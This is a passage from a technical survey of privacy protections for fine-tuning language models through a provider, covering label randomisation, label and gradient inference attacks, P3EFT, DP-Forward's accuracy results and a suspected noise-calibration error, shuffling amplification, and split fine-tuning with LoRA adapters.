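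The third column can be derived by coding "urgent" as +1 and "routine" as −1. A message with true label y is reported as y with probability p and as −y with probability 1 − p, so the average report is (2p − 1) · y. The part of the training gradient that depends on the label shrinks by the same factor on average. Flipping labels does not shrink the random variation between examples, and averaging over n examples reduces that variation only by a factor of √n. Making up for the weaker signal therefore takes roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many examples.

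In the earlier example, with 5,000 urgent and 5,000 routine messages, the embedding noise shifted the provider's estimate of the direction separating the two groups by about 34 degrees. If the clinic also randomises the labels at ε = 1, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to 46% of its original size while the noise stays the same, so the error grows to about 55 degrees. The clinic would need about 47,000 messages in total, rather than 10,000, to bring the error back to 34 degrees.

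### Correcting for a known noise rate

Randomised labels also distort the probabilities a model learns. If a message has a true probability η of being urgent, the clinic reports it as urgent with probability (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · η. At ε = 1, that is 73% for a message that is certainly urgent and 27% for one that is certainly routine. A true probability of 50% stays at 50%, so a clinic that always picks the more likely label needs no correction if it has enough data. But if it wants to flag every message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent, it has to set the threshold on the model's output at about 32%.

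The provider knows p, so it can undo the distortion. One way is to let the model predict η, convert the prediction with the formula above, and compare the result with the reported label. Another is to change the loss:

corrected loss = [ p · loss(reported label) − (1 − p) · loss(other label) ] / (2p − 1).

Averaged over the random flips, this exactly equals the loss on the true label. At ε = 1, the reported label gets a weight of 1.58 and the other label a weight of −0.58. The correction removes the bias but not the randomness, and the larger weights amplify the variation between examples. The last two columns of the table therefore still apply.

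Either correction is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. Drawing a fresh random label in every epoch would use more of the budget, just as drawing fresh embedding noise does. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) therefore randomise each label once and reuse the randomised label throughout training.

### Pruning a large label set

Suppose the clinic routes messages to 20 departments. At ε = 1, randomised response keeps the true department only 12.5% of the time. Ghazi and colleagues improve on this by using a prior, a rough estimate of how likely each label is, made without looking at the true one. For each k, their method adds up the prior probabilities of the k likeliest labels and multiplies the sum by e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). It picks the k with the largest product and applies randomised response to those k labels only. If the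 true label is not among them, it reports one of the k at random. The choice of k does not depend on the true label, so the guarantee remains ε.

For the chest-pain message, the prior might be 60% cardiology, 25% pharmacy and 10% general practice, with the remaining 5% spread across the other 17 departments. The products for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, so the method keeps the two most likely departments and reports the right one 62% of the time. Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other ε-private method reports the right department more often, provided the prior is correct.

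However, this measure makes the method look slightly better than it is. Always answering "cardiology" would be right 60% of the time without using the private label. The method also never reports a department outside the top two, so if the prior is the same for every message, the model gets no training examples labelled with a rare class. *BlockRR* (2026), which presents a scheme that applies different randomisation rules to different parts of the label set, criticises an earlier method for discarding minority labels in this way, which makes that method unsuitable where accuracy on each class matters.

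When no public prior exists, Ghazi and colleagues train in stages. They split the data into parts, randomise the first part's labels in the ordinary way, train a model on them, and use its predictions as the prior for the next part's labels. Each label still goes through the randomiser only once.

Their setting assumes that the inputs are public, but the clinic's messages are private. If the clinic computes the prior from the clean text with a small model of its own, the reported label will reveal which departments that model rated as likely. With k = 1, the reported label is the model's top prediction for the text. A safe prior has to be the same for all messages or be computed from the noisy embedding.

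### Protecting the embedding and the label together

Suppose the customer draws the noise for the embedding and the label independently, with a metric budget of ε₁ for the embedding and a budget of ε₂ for the label. Du and colleagues prove a joint bound of

ε₁ · d(X, X′) + ε₂,

where d is the angle between the two clean embeddings. At ε₁ = 8 and ε₂ = 1, the worst case is 8π + 1, or about 26, and nearly all of it comes from the embedding.

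In *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove that in the local model, error falls significantly faster with more data when only the labels need protection than when the inputs need it too. In the central model, removing the protection on inputs improves the error only by a constant factor.

Du and colleagues tested the combination in 2023 with BERT on three two-class tasks: the sentiment of short film-review excerpts (SST-2), the sentiment of full film reviews (IMDb), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). They fixed the metric budget for the embedding at 8 and varied the label budget up to 3. Randomising the labels lowered accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A loss of 0.01 is a good result, but a loss of 0.19 is 38% of the most a model can gain over guessing.

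These training sets had between 25,000 and 105,000 examples. By the rule of thumb above, the smallest would be worth about 1,500 true labels at ε = 0.5, compared with about 600 for the clinic's 10,000 messages. The clinic would therefore probably lose more accuracy than was lost in the experiment, at least at small budgets.

### When the model itself reveals the labels

If the fine-tuning works, the provider can run the finished model on the clinic's noisy embeddings and recover most of the true labels, no matter how much noise the uploaded labels contained.

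Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, call this the simple prediction attack and test it on image classifiers trained with private labels and public images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a model at ε = 0.1 using the method with a prior, which was learned from other images. The model classified 87.6% of new images correctly, and the attack recovered 86.9% of the private training labels. With plain randomised response at the same ε, the model's accuracy was only 15.5% and the attack's was 15.8%. The attack is about as accurate as the model, so a defence that stopped it would also make the model useless.

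Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any ε and δ above zero, there are datasets from which an attacker can recover a share of the labels arbitrarily close to 100%. If the input fully determines the label, an attacker who knows the rule can work out the labels without any upload. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can learn it from enough noisy labels. In their example, the inputs fall into two equal groups, everyone in a group has the same label, and the model takes a majority vote within each group. The expected share of labels it gets wrong is at most 2 · exp(−(p − ½)² · n) for n examples. With 10,000 messages at ε = 0.1, where p is 0.525, this upper limit is about 0.4%.

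Their reply to the objection is that differential privacy never promised to hide what many records have in common. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with the Bayes classifier, the best possible guesser that knows the general pattern but has seen none of the training labels. They prove that label privacy limits the attacker's advantage over this guesser to

1 − 2 / (1 + e^ε).

This equals 2p − 1 for two classes, so the third column of the table measures both the signal left for training and the most an attacker can gain from the private labels. On a large set of advertising clicks, the attack recovered nearly 97% of the labels but still did worse than the baseline at moderate ε, because clicks are rare and guessing "no click" every time is nearly always right.

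The reply describes the guarantee correctly, but it also shows that label noise achieves little when the text predicts the label well. Suppose the finished model gives the chest-pain message a 90% chance of being urgent. At ε = 1, a report of "urgent" raises this to 96% and a report of "routine" lowers it to 77%, so the provider would guess "urgent" either way. Label noise mainly protects the exceptions, such as a routine-looking message that a nurse marked urgent because of something in the patient's file. It does not protect the labelling rule itself, which could matter a great deal to a bank whose labels record its own lending decisions.

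The clinic has one protection that Wu and colleagues' setting lacks, because its inputs are noisy too. If embedding noise keeps every possible classifier below 80% on single messages, the simple prediction attack also stays below 80%, and so do the clinic's own predictions.

### Text as the label

Many customers want a model that writes replies, not one that sorts messages. The label at each position is then the next token, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At ε = 8 per token, randomised response keeps the true token with probability 2,981 / (2,981 + 49,999), or about 6%. It would keep about one token in a 20-token reply, for a total budget of 160. Keeping half of the tokens would take ε = 10.8 per token. If the whole reply has to share a budget of 8, each token gets ε = 0.4 and has about a 1 in 33,500 chance of being kept.

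Pruning does not solve this problem. A language model can supply an excellent prior over the next token, but that prior depends on the preceding words, so the shortlist would reveal the context. If the customer computes the prior from words it has already randomised, the prior is much worse. Pruning would also tend to remove names, drug doses and other unexpected words, which are often what the customer wants the model to learn.

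The more basic problem is that in next-token training the targets are the input text shifted by one position, so a customer that adds noise to the embeddings but uploads the unaltered targets still reveals the text. Training only on the replies keeps the patients' messages out of the targets, but replies tend to repeat what the patient wrote.

### Preferences

Preference labels are much better suited to randomised response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on human judgements, each example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response someone preferred. That label is one bit, however long the responses are. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the two-class formula to these labels.

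Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, found that reversing a preference changes the DPO gradient along only one direction, which depends on the text and not on the preference. Let ψ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the model still favours the wrong response. The true preference moves the model along this direction by an amount proportional to ψ, and the reversed preference by an amount proportional to ψ − 1. Their method, PrivDPO, replaces ψ with

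- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

The average is still ψ. Jiang and colleagues present this as an alternative to randomised response, and their trainer sees the true preferences. But putting ψ and ψ − 1 into the corrected-loss formula gives the same two values. A customer could therefore flip the preferences before sending them and let the provider apply the correction, which would give the same result with a local guarantee.

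This also means their comparison with plain randomised response estimates how much the correction helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 161,000 conversations with preference labels and measured how often it ranked the preferred response higher on test data. At ε = 1, it did so 63.6% of the time with the correction and 60.3% without it, compared with 64.8% when trained on the true preferences. For a 32-billion-parameter model at ε = 0.5, the figures were 65.2% with the correction and 55.5% without it. Most of the results come from a single run each.

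Jiang and colleagues also measured how much better an attacker guesses preferences in the training set than preferences outside it, a gap similar to Wu and colleagues' advantage. On the same conversations, the gap was 9.76 percentage points with ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5, it was 0.17 points with plain randomised response and 0.01 with PrivDPO.

DPO usually follows a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, which would reveal every preference before the private stage began. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both responses equally. The provider still needs the prompts and both responses, because DPO computes the probability of every token in them. The method suits a customer whose texts are public or machine-written and who needs to hide only which responses people preferred.

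### Keeping the labels at home

A customer can also keep all the labels in-house and run the model's last layers itself. The provider sends the customer the output of the earlier layers. The customer computes the loss and sends back a gradient, which the provider uses to update its layers.

The gradient reveals the label. With two classes and a single final layer with weight vector w, the gradient for one message is (predicted probability − label) · w, where the label is 1 for urgent and 0 for routine. The term in brackets is negative for every urgent message and positive for every routine one, so the gradients point in opposite directions and the provider can use them to separate the two classes.

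Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021) showed in *ExPLoit* that adding layers on the customer's side does not reliably prevent an attacker from recovering the labels. Their attack replaces the unknown final layers and the unknown labels with stand-ins, then adjusts both until they produce the gradients the attacker received. It also pushes the guessed labels towards the known class frequencies and makes each guess close to certain. On CIFAR-10, the attack grouped 99.96% of the images correctly. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figure was 94.38%, or 65.74% when the label owner held a larger part of the model. These tests covered images and advertising data, not text.

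Kariyappa and Qureshi tried adding noise to the gradients as a defence. On handwritten digits, this cut the attack's accuracy by 77% and the model's by 4%. On CIFAR-10, a similar cut in the attack's accuracy lowered the model's by 38%.

When the labels are text, an attacker can reconstruct much of that text from the gradients. In *DualGuard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient attacks on three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, whose first and last layers stayed with the customer. They scored the reconstructions by their overlap with the original text, with 100 for a perfect match. One attack averaged about 86 without a defence and 81 with *DP-Forward* noise on the embeddings. Noise on the gradients reduced that score to about 1 but did almost nothing against attacks on the embeddings. A customer training a model to write text would therefore have to protect both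 the gradients and the embeddings.

### P3EFT: disguised gradients and adapters

*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) presents P3EFT, a method that hides the gradients without making them less accurate. The customer trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while the provider's large model stays fixed. The customer stores the adapters and a small final layer, and the provider does the heavy computation.

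The customer can disguise the gradient g that it sends because the backward pass through a fixed model is linear in g. It sends g + z to one server and g − z to another, where z is a large random vector, and averages the two answers to get exactly the result for g. Privacy depends on the servers not sharing the vectors they receive. With a single server, the customer sends several random-looking vectors and combines the answers using secret coefficients.

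The provider could also read the labels from the model's internal outputs, which separate into one cluster per class as training proceeds. P3EFT therefore trains two or more sets of adapters and mixes their outputs with secret random weights. During training, it also penalises any set whose outputs alone predict the labels.

The table shows some of the results. "Leak" is the highest score any of three attacks reached during training. Guessing would score about 50, or 33 on MNLI, which has three classes. "Fixed model" means the customer trains only its own final layer and sends back no gradients.

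| Model and task | Fixed model: accuracy / leak | Ordinary LoRA: accuracy / leak | P3EFT: accuracy / leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-XXL, SST-2 | 82.9 / 53.9 | 96.9 / 99.1 | 96.5 / 62.6 |
| DeBERTa-XXL, QNLI | 72.6 / 51.5 | 96.0 / 99.1 | 95.6 / 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-XXL, MNLI | 49.2 / 34.2 | 91.9 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 37.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 94.6 / 59.1 | 97.4 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 68.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, QNLI | 77.0 / 53.3 | 95.0 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 62.9 |

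Zmushko and colleagues compared P3EFT with a method based on randomised response. With DeBERTa on SST-2 at ε = 0.2, that method reached 92.3% accuracy and a leak of 97.2. Wu and colleagues' argument explains such results better than Zmushko and colleagues' view that formal privacy bounds are loose in practice. The model had learned the pattern, and its internal outputs revealed it. P3EFT avoids much of this leakage because the provider never holds the final layer or the mixing weights, and so cannot simply run the finished classifier.

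P3EFT, however, has no formal guarantee for the whole procedure, and it is weakest when there is only one provider. Zmushko and colleagues calculate that, against a server that knows the customer's final layer, hiding every label in a two-class batch can take as many vectors as there are examples in the batch. The server also receives the updated adapters at each step and can infer the gradient from the change. They propose alternating between servers, using sealed hardware, or adding noise to the adapters, which can slow training.

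P3EFT also sends the input text to the provider in the clear, because it protects only the labels. Zmushko and colleagues leave combining it with input protection to future work. For some tasks, a customer may not need P3EFT. On SST-2 with LLaMA-2, training only the final layer on the customer's own machine scored within 1.2 points of P3EFT, and nothing the customer sent to the provider depended on the labels. On QNLI, the same approach scored nearly 18 points lower than P3EFT.

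## Accuracy against noise in controlled classification experiments

Two 2023 studies by Du and colleagues provide the basic measurements of how much embedding noise lowers BERT's accuracy. The sentence-embedding study uses the two metric mechanisms, and *DP-Forward* uses Gaussian noise. In both, the researchers trained BERT for three epochs, added noise to both the training and test embeddings, and measured accuracy on two-class tasks. Both studies include the two film-review tasks, SST-2 and IMDb. The sentence-embedding study adds QNLI, and *DP-Forward* adds QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

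The SST-2 test set has only 872 sentences, so an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of nearly two points. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between training runs. Differences of a point on SST-2 therefore mean little, but IMDb's 25,000 test reviews are enough to detect differences of about half a point.

### Sixteen dimensions and 768

In the sentence-embedding study, Du and colleagues set the metric budget to 10 and varied the number of dimensions that received noise. These are the results on SST-2, in percent:

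| Dimensions | Purkayastha | Planar Laplace | No noise | Highest possible with planar Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 99 |
| 32 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 96 |
| 64 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 89 |
| 128 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 92.4 | 81 |
| 256 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 92.3 | 73 |
| 512 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 92.9 | 67 |
| 768 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 92.1 | 64 |

In 768 dimensions, the models are barely more accurate than random guessing. In 16 dimensions, the Purkayastha mechanism's accuracy is within one percentage point of the noiseless model's, a difference of eight test sentences. The other two tasks follow the same pattern. Without noise, reducing the embeddings to 16 dimensions does not lower accuracy on these tasks, because a yes-or-no answer needs very few directions. Du and colleagues warn that a few much more complicated tasks lose accuracy when the dimension falls below about 10.

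The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier when the two classes are equally common and their embeddings sit at opposite points of the sphere, as far apart as normalisation allows. The planar Laplace results stay below this limit at every embedding size on all three tasks, but come fairly close between 64 and 512 dimensions. To reach that accuracy on SST-2, training must have separated the embeddings of positive and negative reviews, typically by about three quarters of the maximum distance.

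The researchers also fixed the dimension at 16 and varied the privacy budget from 1 to 12. Planar Laplace noise did better at budgets of 4 and below, by up to 14 points on QNLI, and Purkayastha noise did slightly better above 8. Purkayastha noise has an advantage in these comparisons because its privacy guarantee is looser at the same setting.

A budget of 10 can only refer to a single upload of each test embedding. Dividing it over three uploads would have capped accuracy in 16 dimensions at about 79%. If the training embeddings received the same noise, three epochs bring the plain ε to 60 or 94, depending on the mechanism. The 92% result is evidence that a classifier can learn despite this noise, but such a large plain ε guarantees very little in the worst case.

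### *DP-Forward* and the highest possible accuracy

*DP-Forward* offers the stronger guarantee, plain LDP for the whole text. Its main experiment adds Gaussian noise to BERT's output in all 768 dimensions, with δ = 0.00001. The first four columns below give the paper's results, in percent. The other three are calculations that are not in the paper.

| Stated ε | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP | Highest possible, sensitivity 2 | Highest possible, sensitivity 1 | Actual ε if the noise assumed sensitivity 1 |
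|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 63.1 | 52.8 | 55.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 66.9 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 95.2 | 19 |

Without noise, the models reach accuracies of 91.8%, 83.8% and 90.2%. An accuracy of 63% on QQP is no better than always answering "no", because about 63% of the question pairs have different meanings.

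The "highest possible" columns give Φ(1/σ), the accuracy limit for two equally common classes and embeddings of length 1. The paper states a sensitivity of 2C and sets C to 1. At ε = 4, this sensitivity requires σ = 2.16, which gives a limit of 67.8%.

The reported accuracies on SST-2 and IMDb exceed this maximum in every row. On SST-2, the excess at ε = 0.5 is small enough to be chance, but at ε = 4 it is nearly ten points, which is too large to be chance with 872 sentences. QQP has unequal classes, so its maximum is a little higher, about 70% at ε = 4 and 81% at ε = 8. The reported QQP accuracies exceed those values too.

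With noise for a sensitivity of 1, every result in the table falls below the maximum, though only narrowly at ε = 1 (60.2% against 60.6%). The mistake would be easy to make, because a sensitivity of C is correct when comparing an embedding with a vector of zeros. LDP, however, must hold for any two embeddings, and they can point in opposite directions.

The paper reports noise of about 0.6 at ε = 8, which fits this explanation if 0.6 is a standard deviation. However, the paper calls it a variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.77 and the actual ε about 14, still well above 8.

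The accuracies alone cannot prove that this particular error occurred, because a program that failed to add noise to some of the test embeddings could also produce results above the maximum. The experiment code, which Du and colleagues released, could settle the question. The comparison with the maximum also covers only the noise added at test time, so it does not show how much noise the training embeddings received.

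If the slip did occur, the experiments are still useful, because a reader can match each accuracy to the ε that the noise actually provides. An actual ε of 8 falls between the rows labelled 2 and 4, and interpolating gives accuracies of about 75% on SST-2, 69% on IMDb and 75% on QQP. The loss on SST-2 is then about 17 points instead of four, and accuracy on QQP is only 12 points higher than always answering "no" would give.

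*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a similar warning about image classifiers. Adding noise after the first attention block left test accuracy close to that of the noiseless model at every setting. The paper does not count this as robustness because it has no proven limit on how far a change in the image can move the values that receive the noise. High accuracy under noise is encouraging only if the noise is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

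### Why later layers tolerate more noise

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues added the noise at different depths of BERT, which has 12 layers. This table shows their accuracies at a *central* ε of about 3, which corresponds to a much larger local ε. The second column gives the number of parameters the customer has to hold, out of about 110 million.

| Noise added after | Customer's parameters (millions) | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
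|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 24 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Layer 1 | 31 | 81.0 | 50.2 | 78.9 |
| Layer 3 | 45 | 83.9 | 75.5 | 85.9 |
| Layer 5 | 59 | 86.6 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Layer 7 | 73 | 88.2 | 78.8 | 88.9 |
| Layer 9 | 88 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Layer 11 | 102 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
| Final output | 109 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| DP-SGD, for comparison | | 87.1 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| No noise | | 91.8 | 83.8 | 90.2 |

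The IMDb model learns nothing when noise is added at the input, but accuracy on all three tasks is within about two points of the noiseless model's when noise is added at the final output.

The maximum accuracy is the same at every depth, because it depends only on the length of the embedding and the size of the noise. However, the share of that length that separates the two classes changes with depth. At the input, a positive and a negative review share most of their words, and the few that differ can appear anywhere, so the difference between the classes is a small part of the embedding and lies in different coordinates for different reviews. A layer must also combine "not" with "good" to capture the negation, and if their vectors are noisy, it combines the noise too. By the last layer, BERT has already combined the words from clean text and can represent the class along a single direction,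 so the classifier can use that direction and ignore the noise in the others.

Du and colleagues give two related reasons why accuracy improves when noise is added later in the model. Later noise directly affects fewer of the model's parameters, and at the final output BERT reduces a matrix with one row per token to a single vector. The improvement isn't perfectly smooth, and the exact position can matter a lot even within one layer. At a local ε of 16, accuracy on SST-2 was about 20 points higher with noise after the last step of layer 1 than with noise after the first step.

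A customer who can only run the input layer can improve accuracy only by accepting a weaker guarantee. When Du and colleagues protected one token at a time instead of the whole text, accuracy on IMDb rose from 50% to about 70%. Accuracy can still be low with a weaker guarantee. The sentence-embedding study reports that an earlier method that trained on noisy token embeddings reached only 56% on SST-2, with a per-token metric budget of 125.

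Running more layers of BERT is a small burden for the customer, since each layer adds about 7 million parameters and the whole model fits on a laptop. But to get past 88% accuracy on SST-2 in this experiment, the customer had to hold about two thirds of the model and do more than half of its layers' computation. The same proportions of a large proprietary model would be a serious burden, even if the provider agreed to share that much of it.

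The depth at which noise is added also helps explain the low accuracy that *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports for an adapted version of *DP-Forward*. On BERT at ε = 3, the method scored 51.7% on SST-2 and 49.5% on QNLI, compared with 92.0% and 91.4% on plain text. The paper describes the method as adding noise to the input embeddings, the worst position in the table. For that position, the original *DP-Forward* paper reports 55.0% on SST-2 at ε = 2 and 59.5% at ε = 4. The retest's SST-2 accuracy is a few points lower, but it doesn't contradict the results for deeper layers.

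A model also needs to be trained on noisy embeddings. Du and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD, which does not add noise to embeddings, and then added embedding noise at test time. Its accuracy on SST-2 fell by about ten points, to 77.9%.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

Du and colleagues report that their method beats DP-SGD by up to 7.7 points of accuracy. The largest gap is on QQP at a central ε of about 1, where adding noise to the final output gives 89.9% and DP-SGD gives 82.2%. On the film reviews, the lead is two to four points. The method beats DP-SGD only when the noise is added deeper in the model. With noise at the input or after the first layer, DP-SGD is well ahead on all three tasks.

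The comparison favors DP-SGD in one respect, because DP-SGD classified clean test texts while *DP-Forward* had to classify noisy ones. But the batch size puts DP-SGD at a disadvantage. The paper lists a single set of training settings, including batches of 32 examples, and serious users of DP-SGD tend to choose much larger batches. DP-SGD adds its noise once per batch, so larger batches spread the same noise over more examples. The paper mentions earlier work that made DP-SGD practical for pre-training with batches in the millions.

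Published results for better versions of DP-SGD were already close to those of *DP-Forward*. Du and colleagues quote accuracies of 92.5% on SST-2 and 85.7% on QQP from a 2022 study by Yu and colleagues at a central ε of 6.7. Those models started from RoBERTa, an improved BERT, so it is fairer to compare how much accuracy each method lost relative to training without privacy. The models in the 2022 study lost 2.3 and 6.2 points, while *DP-Forward* lost less than 1.7 points at a central ε of about 3.

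The sentence-embedding study uses a different number from the same table by Yu and colleagues, comparing its own results with ordinary DP-SGD's average of 68.5% over four tasks. It concludes that local noise on embeddings gives more accurate models as well as a stronger guarantee. This baseline is weak, because the table also includes better variants. The paper also acknowledges, in an earlier section, that metric LDP and the central guarantee of DP-SGD are not directly comparable.

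Central methods have improved since. In *DP-SelFT*, from 2026, fine-tuning all of RoBERTa-large under a central ε of 1 reaches 93.0% on SST-2, and training only selected layers raises this to 94.2%. These runs used 1,024 training records, while *DP-Forward* used 67,349. Much of the difference comes from the starting model, which is three times the size of BERT and much better trained. With OPT-350M, a model of similar size, the same two methods reach 87.7% and 88.8%. On QQP, RoBERTa-large reaches 76% to 79% at this ε, well below the figures in *DP-Forward*, but with so few training records this is weak evidence about the privacy methods.

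*DP-Forward* has also lost much of its speed advantage. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that DP-SGD needed more than three times as much training time and memory, because the software had to handle a separate gradient for every example. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* (2025) presents FlashDP, a method that computes these gradients only once. On a model with 13 billion parameters, FlashDP ran at 90% of the speed of ordinary training and used no extra memory.

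DP-SGD looks like the better choice on the recent figures if the clinic could run the training itself on a good open model. It does not protect the data from the provider at any ε, so it is not an option if the provider has to do the training.

### The local ε behind a central ε of 1

Du and colleagues add a step called shuffling so that they can compare a local method with a central one. Someone other than the provider collects all the noisy embeddings, removes anything that identifies their source, and passes them to the provider in random order. The provider then can't tell which embedding came from which message, which adds to the privacy from the noise.

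Suppose one noisy embedding is 1,000 times as likely to come from the chest-pain message as from a question about parking. If the provider knows whose embedding it is, the odds that this patient sent the chest-pain message rather than the parking question rise by a factor of 1,000. If the embedding is one of 67,349 that have been shuffled together, the number in the SST-2 training set, another message could have produced it. The odds that the collection contains the chest-pain message then rise by only about 1,000/67,349, or 1.5%. The provider learns much from a single shuffled embedding only when its factor is comparable to the number of embeddings in the collection.

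The paper reports central ε values of about 1, 3 and 8 after this step, but not the corresponding local values. For SST-2, working backwards with the same accounting gives a local ε of roughly 11, 13 and 17 per upload, assuming the noise matches the sensitivity. If the noise was half of what it should be, as the accuracy check suggests, these values become roughly 28, 34 and 45. Each message is uploaded three times, so its total ε is higher than the per-upload value.

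Accuracy in these experiments hardly depends on ε because a large change in the central ε corresponds to only a modest change in the noise. Adding noise to the final output gives 88.7% accuracy on SST-2 at a central ε of 1 and 90.6% at 8.

To match DP-SGD, which protects labels too, the researchers also flipped each training label with probability 0.1. This is randomised response at ε = 2.2, and it adds almost nothing to the total central ε.

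Du and colleagues compute ε as if one shuffled epoch over N texts were N separate steps, each of which includes any given text with probability 1/N. Under that procedure, called Poisson subsampling, a text has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in an epoch, and this uncertainty lowers the computed ε. In a shuffled epoch every text appears exactly once, so the computed ε can be too low, particularly when there is little noise on each text, as here. Many implementations of DP-SGD make the same substitution, so both sides of the comparison may be affected, but not necessarily by the same amount.

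Liu and colleagues also use a direct theorem about shuffling, in which the amplified ε shrinks with the square root of the crowd size but grows exponentially with the local ε. With 10,000 messages, δ = 0.00001 and two inputs at distance 1, the amplified ε is about 0.2 for a local ε of 1 and about 0.47 for a local ε of 2. These are strong central guarantees, but Gaussian noise at either local ε leaves the classifier not far above chance. The accurate models need a local ε of about 10 or more, where the exponential growth cancels most of the benefit of shuffling.

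The clinic could do the shuffling itself, since it holds all the messages. It would have to strip timestamps and file order, and send the three noisy versions of each message in a way that prevents the provider from linking them. Shuffling does not protect a message that arrives after training, because the patient needs an answer about that particular message, so the provider sees one embedding and returns one result. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language-model queries in general, and propose that the customer add many dummy queries. Without a measure like this, only the local ε applies.

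### What freezing the client part would change

Both studies trained the client part on the private texts along with the rest of the model. This is easy in an experiment because the same researchers hold the texts and both halves of the model. A real provider does not have the raw text. Secure aggregation would not help the clinic, because it is the only customer in its training run and there are no other updates to combine with its own.

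The clinic could update the client part on its own machines, but it would then have to run the backward pass as well as the forward pass, and the formal guarantee would have a gap.

Freezing the client part avoids these problems, but neither study reports accuracy in that setting, and it would probably be much lower. The results above depend on training that pushes the two classes towards opposite sides of the sphere. A model that has not been trained for the task is unlikely to separate the classes this way, and its embeddings of different texts often point in broadly similar directions.

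If the embeddings of an urgent and a routine message typically have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart, out of a possible 2. In the 16-dimensional setup with planar Laplace noise at a metric budget of 10, the highest possible accuracy falls from 99% at the maximum distance to 78% at 0.63. With Gaussian noise at an actual ε of 8, it falls from 80% to 60%.

Freezing layers lowers accuracy even without noise. In the label experiments by Zmushko and colleagues, freezing all the layers lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 14 points for DeBERTa but by less than three for LLaMA-2, so a stronger model may already separate the classes well enough on an easy task.

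The customer can recover some of the separation without using private data. Before normalising, it could subtract an average embedding computed on public text, which would remove the direction that all texts share and spread the embeddings over more of the sphere. The provider could also train the client part on a public dataset for a similar task before freezing it. This would be easy for film reviews, but a suitable public dataset may not exist for a clinic's triage labels.

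Freezing the client's layers may also change the best position for the noise. Noise near the output worked best in the depth experiment in *DP-Forward*, which trained all the layers at every position. When the client's layers are frozen, moving the noise toward the output increases the number of layers that cannot learn the task, so the best position may well be somewhere in the middle, though this experiment can't show where.

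## Larger models and text generation: experiments with split fine-tuning

Most experiments on larger models freeze both the client part and the provider's original layers. The provider trains only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer multiplies its input by W + BA. In Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many.

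### One round of split fine-tuning

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the whole exchange. In their simplest version, the provider sends the customer only the embedding layer. The customer looks up the vector of every token in its dataset, adds noise, and uploads all the noisy vectors at once. The labels stay with the customer. Training then repeats three steps for each batch:

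1. The provider runs the stored noisy vectors through its layers and the adapter, and sends the customer the model's output.
2. The customer compares the output with the true labels, computes the loss, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the output.
3. The provider carries this gradient back through its layers and updates the adapter.

The gradient that the customer returns reveals the label (see the section on labels). The leak is worse when the model generates text, because the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary and the only negative entry in the gradient belongs to the true next token.

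### Snapping noisy vectors back to real tokens

Shen and colleagues call their method Split-and-Privatize. A revised version, *SAP* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the AI conference IJCAI. Both versions add planar Laplace noise to each token's vector, with a metric budget η. When the client part is only the embedding layer, the customer then replaces each noisy vector with the nearest vector in the embedding table. The upload is therefore a sequence of real tokens, which the customer could also send as text with some words swapped.

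The 2023 experiments used RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. At η = 50, the noise vector has an average length of about 20, but its component along the line between two particular tokens is typically only 0.64. The noise replaces one token with the other only if it moves the embedding past the halfway point between them, so many tokens stay the same.

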